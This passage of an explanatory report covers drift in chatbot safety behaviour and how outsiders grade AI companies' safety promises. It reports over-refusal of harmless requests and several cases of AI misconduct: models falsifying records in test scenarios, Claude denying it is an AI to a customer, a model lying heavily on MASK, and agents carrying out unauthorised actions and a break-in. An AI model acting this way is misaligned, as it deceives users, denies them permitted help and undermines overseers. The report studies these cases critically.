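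In these scenarios, a fictional employer sets the targets. A model that falsifies records to meet them is a danger to the businesses that use it, but its behaviour isn't evidence that OpenAI or xAI loosened a guardrail to meet its own targets.

### Changes nobody announced

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through the API twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to an updated model. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. Two researchers who each ran only one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions, both correct at the time.

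*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system for detecting changes in what models refuse. Every two weeks, it prompts models to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Most of this text is harmless, so a refusal usually counts as over-refusal. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

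Almost the whole drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may come from GPT-5 citing length less often, rather than from a major loosening. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. However, a model's stated reason for refusing isn't always reliable. For example, GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of passages longer than one it had refused as too long. GPT-5 also sometimes altered the text instead of openly refusing, and Dai and colleagues did not count these cases as refusals.

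AI Watchman also found sudden changes in refusals on particular topics. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's showed no increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, and GPT-4.1's refusals on that topic rose soon afterwards. Each topic has only about ten pages, so a few refusals can change these percentages a lot.

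Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the requests 100 times each with GPT-4.1. The model openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had never recorded a refusal of that page. These results make it more likely that the increase was real, and they show that a single run can miss a page the model usually refuses.

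### Evidence that newer models are safer

The broadest comparison suggests that safety behaviour has improved. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 on the same 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Newer models violated medical ethics less often, with a correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. An early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo committed violations in 93.3% of cases, while Claude models from version 4 onwards averaged 13.5%.

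A model could get a good score by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also gave each model 270 harmless instructions. Across all 72 models, those with fewer violations did not refuse more harmless instructions. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer versions generally did. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. Each family had only seven models, but this suggests that companies whose models are already very safe still face a trade-off between preventing violations and accepting harmless instructions.

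Claude models have also become better at following Anthropic's constitution, the company's published statement of how Claude should behave. Researchers divided the document into 205 testable rules and had an AI model try to make Claude break them in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 broke about 15% of the rules, Sonnet 4.5 about 7% and Sonnet 4.6 about 2%. Sonnet 4.6 broke only about four rules, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the overall fall is too large to be due to chance.

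This test has a weakness because Claude models ran the conversations and reviewed the suspected violations, and they might share blind spots with the models under test. Some failures persisted in the newest generation. When a business gave Claude Opus 4.6 the role of a human employee, the model repeatedly denied being an AI to a customer who sincerely asked, putting the paying business's instructions ahead of the customer's interest in honesty.

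### Why the results disagree

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in long conversations about delusions and worse on Ford and colleagues' adversarial prompts. Both results are plausible, because OpenAI had worked specifically on delusions and dependence, and a model can handle a confused user more carefully while complying more with someone trying to misuse it. Whether GPT-5 was safer overall depends on how much each kind of failure matters.

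The definition of failure can change a result even more. Mitra first counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which put Gemma 3's rate at 68.7%. Counting only harmful answers halved it. In the 2023 comparison, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks from the same answers, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%.

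Studies also cover different lengths of time. Nakao and Takemoto study models spanning more than two years, while most of the others compare one version with the next. A product whose failure rate falls from 40% to 20% over six releases might still get worse in two of them. The long-term trend helps in judging the industry, but a user who depends on a chatbot today needs to know about the latest release.

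The evidence suggests that newer models are generally better at refusing plainly harmful instructions, but that each version is not reliably better than the last. The declines in Grok and GPT on the workplace tests are particularly hard to dismiss because they were large and the scenarios and judges stayed the same.

### What drift can show about commercial pressure

None of these studies measured companies' motives. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly, lists budgets, engineering constraints and legal pressure as possible reasons for changes, but does not choose between them. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication when GPT-5 began refusing pages on the subject, but say they can only speculate about a connection. If the two were connected, this would be a case of legal or political pressure tightening a limit.

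Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects over-refusal but not harm, because over-refusal loses customers and harm rarely does. If this kind of competition were the main influence on guardrails, one would expect harmful answers to become more common over time. In the 72-model study, which tested instructions to a hospital robot, they became less common. But few customers want a robot that ignores alarms, so a company loses little by making it safer. Flattery, romantic roleplay and emotional dependence would be a much better test, because some users enjoy them and may leave when a company restricts them.

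Drift can still help rule out explanations. For example, if a new version gave more harmful answers but refused harmless requests at least as often, the company could hardly explain the change as a correction for over-refusal. But that result wouldn't show that growth was the real reason.

A more direct test would compare a product's answers on different subjects before and after a known growth goal, such as the one OpenAI set in October 2025. Researchers would need one group of prompts where strictness probably drives users away, such as requests for reassurance or affection, and another where it drives few away, such as requests for help with weapons. If sycophantic answers rose from 10% to 16% while harmful answers about weapons stayed at 1%, that would be stronger evidence of commercial pressure than a general decline in safety would be. The pattern could also be an accidental effect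 of training on user feedback, so repeating the test around several goals, and at companies without one, would strengthen the evidence. None of the studies described here made this comparison, and researchers can no longer collect answers from versions that companies have withdrawn.

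## Checking a company's safety promises over time

Anyone can save a dated copy of a company's safety promise and check years later whether the company kept it, even if the company has withdrawn the model and researchers can no longer test it. This requires no access to the company or its models, though much of the evidence needed for a definite answer stays private.

### A procedure for outsiders

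1. Copy the promise word for word, with its date, and split it into parts that could turn out differently.
2. Save later versions of the page, and of other pages on the same subject, and compare them with the original.
3. List the events that tested the promise, such as a launch or a bad test result, and note whether each change in wording came before or after them.
4. Find out which team carries out the promise, whether it still exists, and whether it can block a launch.
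5. Look for at least one decision in which keeping the promise cost the company something.
6. Grade each part separately.

How much the later steps can find depends on the promise's exact wording. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI had promised "rigorous measurement" before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering. That promise was so vague that almost nothing could contradict it.

xAI's framework of August 2025 was much easier to check because it contained a number. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That might have been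 a reasonable exception if xAI had announced it before it had a model that needed it.

Outsiders should save copies of more than one of a company's pages, because the company can change a rule on one page and leave it unchanged on another. OpenAI did this when it began allowing ads near some health advice.

Decisions that require a company to give something up deserve the most weight. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is committed to a promise. If keeping the promise requires no sacrifice, a committed company might keep it 95% of the time and an uncommitted one 90%, so seeing it kept raises the chance of commitment only to 51%. If keeping it means cancelling a launch, the figures might be 90% and 30%, and seeing it kept raises the chance to 75%.

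| Grade | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Outsiders can see that the company did what it promised | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions |
| Amended with reasons | The company changed the promise openly and explained why | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training |
| Amended silently | The company changed its practice and left people relying on the old promise | OpenAI allowed ads near some health advice while its launch announcement still ruled them out |
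| Broken | The promise still stands and the company acted against it | xAI released a model above its own limit on lying |
| Untestable | The wording is too loose, or only the company has the evidence | OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT |

"Amended with reasons" doesn't mean that the reasons were good. It means that outsiders can argue with them.

### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

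OpenAI made its promises about ChatGPT in a blog post on 2 May 2025. A company can stop keeping such promises without editing the post, so comparing versions of the page would reveal little. The evidence has to come from what OpenAI did over the next 19 months.

| Promise | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Treat deception as a reason to block a launch | GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | Kept |
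| Treat personality as a reason to block a launch | GPT-5.1, released with lower scores on emotional reliance; no published pass mark | Untestable |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | A sycophancy test in the system card for GPT-5 | Kept for GPT-5 |
| Announce updates, "subtle" or not | Notes on named models | Kept for named models; untestable for smaller changes |
| Explain known limitations | GPT-5.1's lower scores, published with the model | Kept for GPT-5.1 |
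| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases" | The wording commits OpenAI to very little | Untestable |

The grade for deception has the strongest support because OpenAI gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed measured tests. The April 2025 update was a different situation because it had passed its tests and pleased users, although some staff distrusted it. OpenAI promised to block a launch in that situation too, but no public case since then closely resembles it.

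In May 2025, OpenAI said that concerns such as emotional reliance should be able to stop a model's launch. Three months later, it restored GPT-4o, putting customers' wishes ahead of that concern. This is the closest case to a broken promise, although the promise covered launches and so didn't strictly apply to restoring an old model.

OpenAI didn't say which team would carry out the promise, so outsiders have no team to look up. Saachi Jain's statement on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that her safety staff played a large part in that decision, but it doesn't show that they could have blocked the launch on their own.

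OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). This is good evidence of improvement, but only for one release. The tests that OpenAI made standard in October 2025 cover emotional reliance and mental health, and a model could pass both while still praising a hopeless business plan. To assess later models, an outsider would need a sycophancy score for each one, measured in the same way.

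The promise to announce updates is hard to check because outsiders have no list of the changes a company didn't announce. Researchers have found unexplained shifts in OpenAI's models, but mostly through the API, and OpenAI's promise concerned ChatGPT. Someone could give the app the same few hundred prompts every week and look for a release note whenever the answers shifted. A large shift without a note would be strong evidence of a broken promise, though a changed classifier or a switch between models could also cause such a shift.

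OpenAI's commitment to an alpha phase was its least binding, since the company could launch a model without one and not break any promise. One release note describing volunteers who tried a model before launch would change the grade to "kept".

### Who does this checking now

The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It relies on public documents and companies' replies to questions, which can be enough for this purpose. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further ones. A week after the update, Google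 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher plausibly infers that users had been talking to an unannounced model for those seven days, though only Google can confirm this.

Automated trackers cover more companies in less depth. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows 9,467 provisions in the policies of 59 AI platforms. It recently gave a "high" rating to an update that put a new company name in xAI's terms and a "medium" rating to a restructuring of Anthropic's usage policy. A tool like this helps people notice when a page has changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change matters.

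The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies' overall safety practices. For the latest edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for "moving the goalposts" by weakening their promises to pause development.

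An overall grade is a poor substitute for checking a particular promise. Only nine of the 37 indicators concern current harms, the subject closest to consumer products, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall despite a D- on that subject. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the July break-in by OpenAI's agents or the two Astra decisions that followed.

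METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had much more access to internal company information. In 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The reviews didn't cover flattery or self-harm, but they show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access.

| Checker | What it could see | What it lacked |
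|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Public documents and companies' replies | Internal records |
| Future of Life Institute | Public material and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 | Internal records and later events |
| METR (2026), May review | The February report and some non-public material | A say in which evidence Anthropic published |
| METR, October review | The internal version of one section of the August report | Other internal data; Anthropic could veto publication |
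| METR, November assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Unrestricted access to systems and unreleased models; freedom to publish most of the key evidence |

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the published evidence inadequate to show this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

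The terms varied from one review to the next. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. METR's November assessment took 11 weeks of work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and METR had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. That assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions may be justified, but they leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

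Private access did reveal how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research, which a tracker would have missed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement matched the company's best estimate, but most readers would have assumed the figure was further below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

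*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The lack of authority is harder to answer, because a company that disliked a review could refuse the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and outsiders can now check whether the company keeps that promise too.

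Even reviewers who examine a company closely depend on what the company itself notices. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. During that time, an outsider who asked Anthropic whether the safeguard was working would probably have received an honest but wrong answer.

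### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty to disclose changes applies only to the framework. Developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow the framework, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They may still redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

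A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. But according to the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting and exempted misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. At $50 billion a year in revenue, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The embarrassment of an official finding would probably harm the company more than the fine.

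SB 53 wouldn't have covered OpenAI's promises of May 2025, because flattery isn't a catastrophic risk. SB 243, which California also passed in 2025, comes closer. It applies to companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that general products such as ChatGPT may count. As enacted, it requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Outsiders can save the published protocol and track the number of referrals from year to year. People injured by a violation can sue, so the state isn't the only enforcer.

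Older consumer laws may have more force than either. New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta came to $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. To reach the same total under SB 53, a court would have to find 375 violations and impose the maximum penalty of $1 million for each.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then learned of its agents' attack from the victim. If the state proves this, OpenAI's safety promise will have become a misleading statement that costs it money. Investigators can also demand internal records, which no tracker can do. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney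 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks in official filings, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic revised its filing on 10 November, five days after METR's review and shortly before it went public. In the revised filing, it stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A company about to sell shares has good reason to disclose such things, but the timing doesn't prove that the filing rules or METR prompted the statement.

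Securities law protects investors, so it mainly covers broken promises that would affect the value of a company's shares. Courts also tend to treat vague claims, such as a promise to put users first, as ordinary promotion. A specific claim, such as that a company tests every release for sycophancy, would carry much more legal risk if it were false. That risk could lead companies to make sure they run the tests, or to avoid mentioning them.

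### Would strict checking discourage promises?

Strict checking might reward companies that make no promises, since they have none to break. Anthropic's response to SB 53 gives this worry some support. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a second, thinner framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The promises in the second framework are legally enforceable but vague, because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards.

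Rigid promises can also distort the tests that trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if a company did, a checker would find no model on record as crossing the threshold and might wrongly grade the promise as kept.

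Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's policy, and the thinner framework, as necessary flexibility. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he lists costly decisions that Anthropic made anyway, including strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz's summary of the list adds a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are decent evidence of good intentions, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's promises are reliable, except where the company had committed itself beforehand.

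Checking needn't punish a company for fixing a bad rule. OpenAI's old instruction to give flat refusals on self-harm, for example, was probably a mistake. A company that explains such a change before relying on it would be rated "amended with reasons". Checkers can also mark companies down for making no promise at all. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks and urged both to publish full ones.

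Minimum standards would make companies less tempted to write weak promises. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, which is a good reason not to write every test into law. A much narrower standard for consumer chatbots could let companies revise their tests for sycophancy or self-harm whenever they liked, as long as they ran the old and new tests once on the same model and published both scores.
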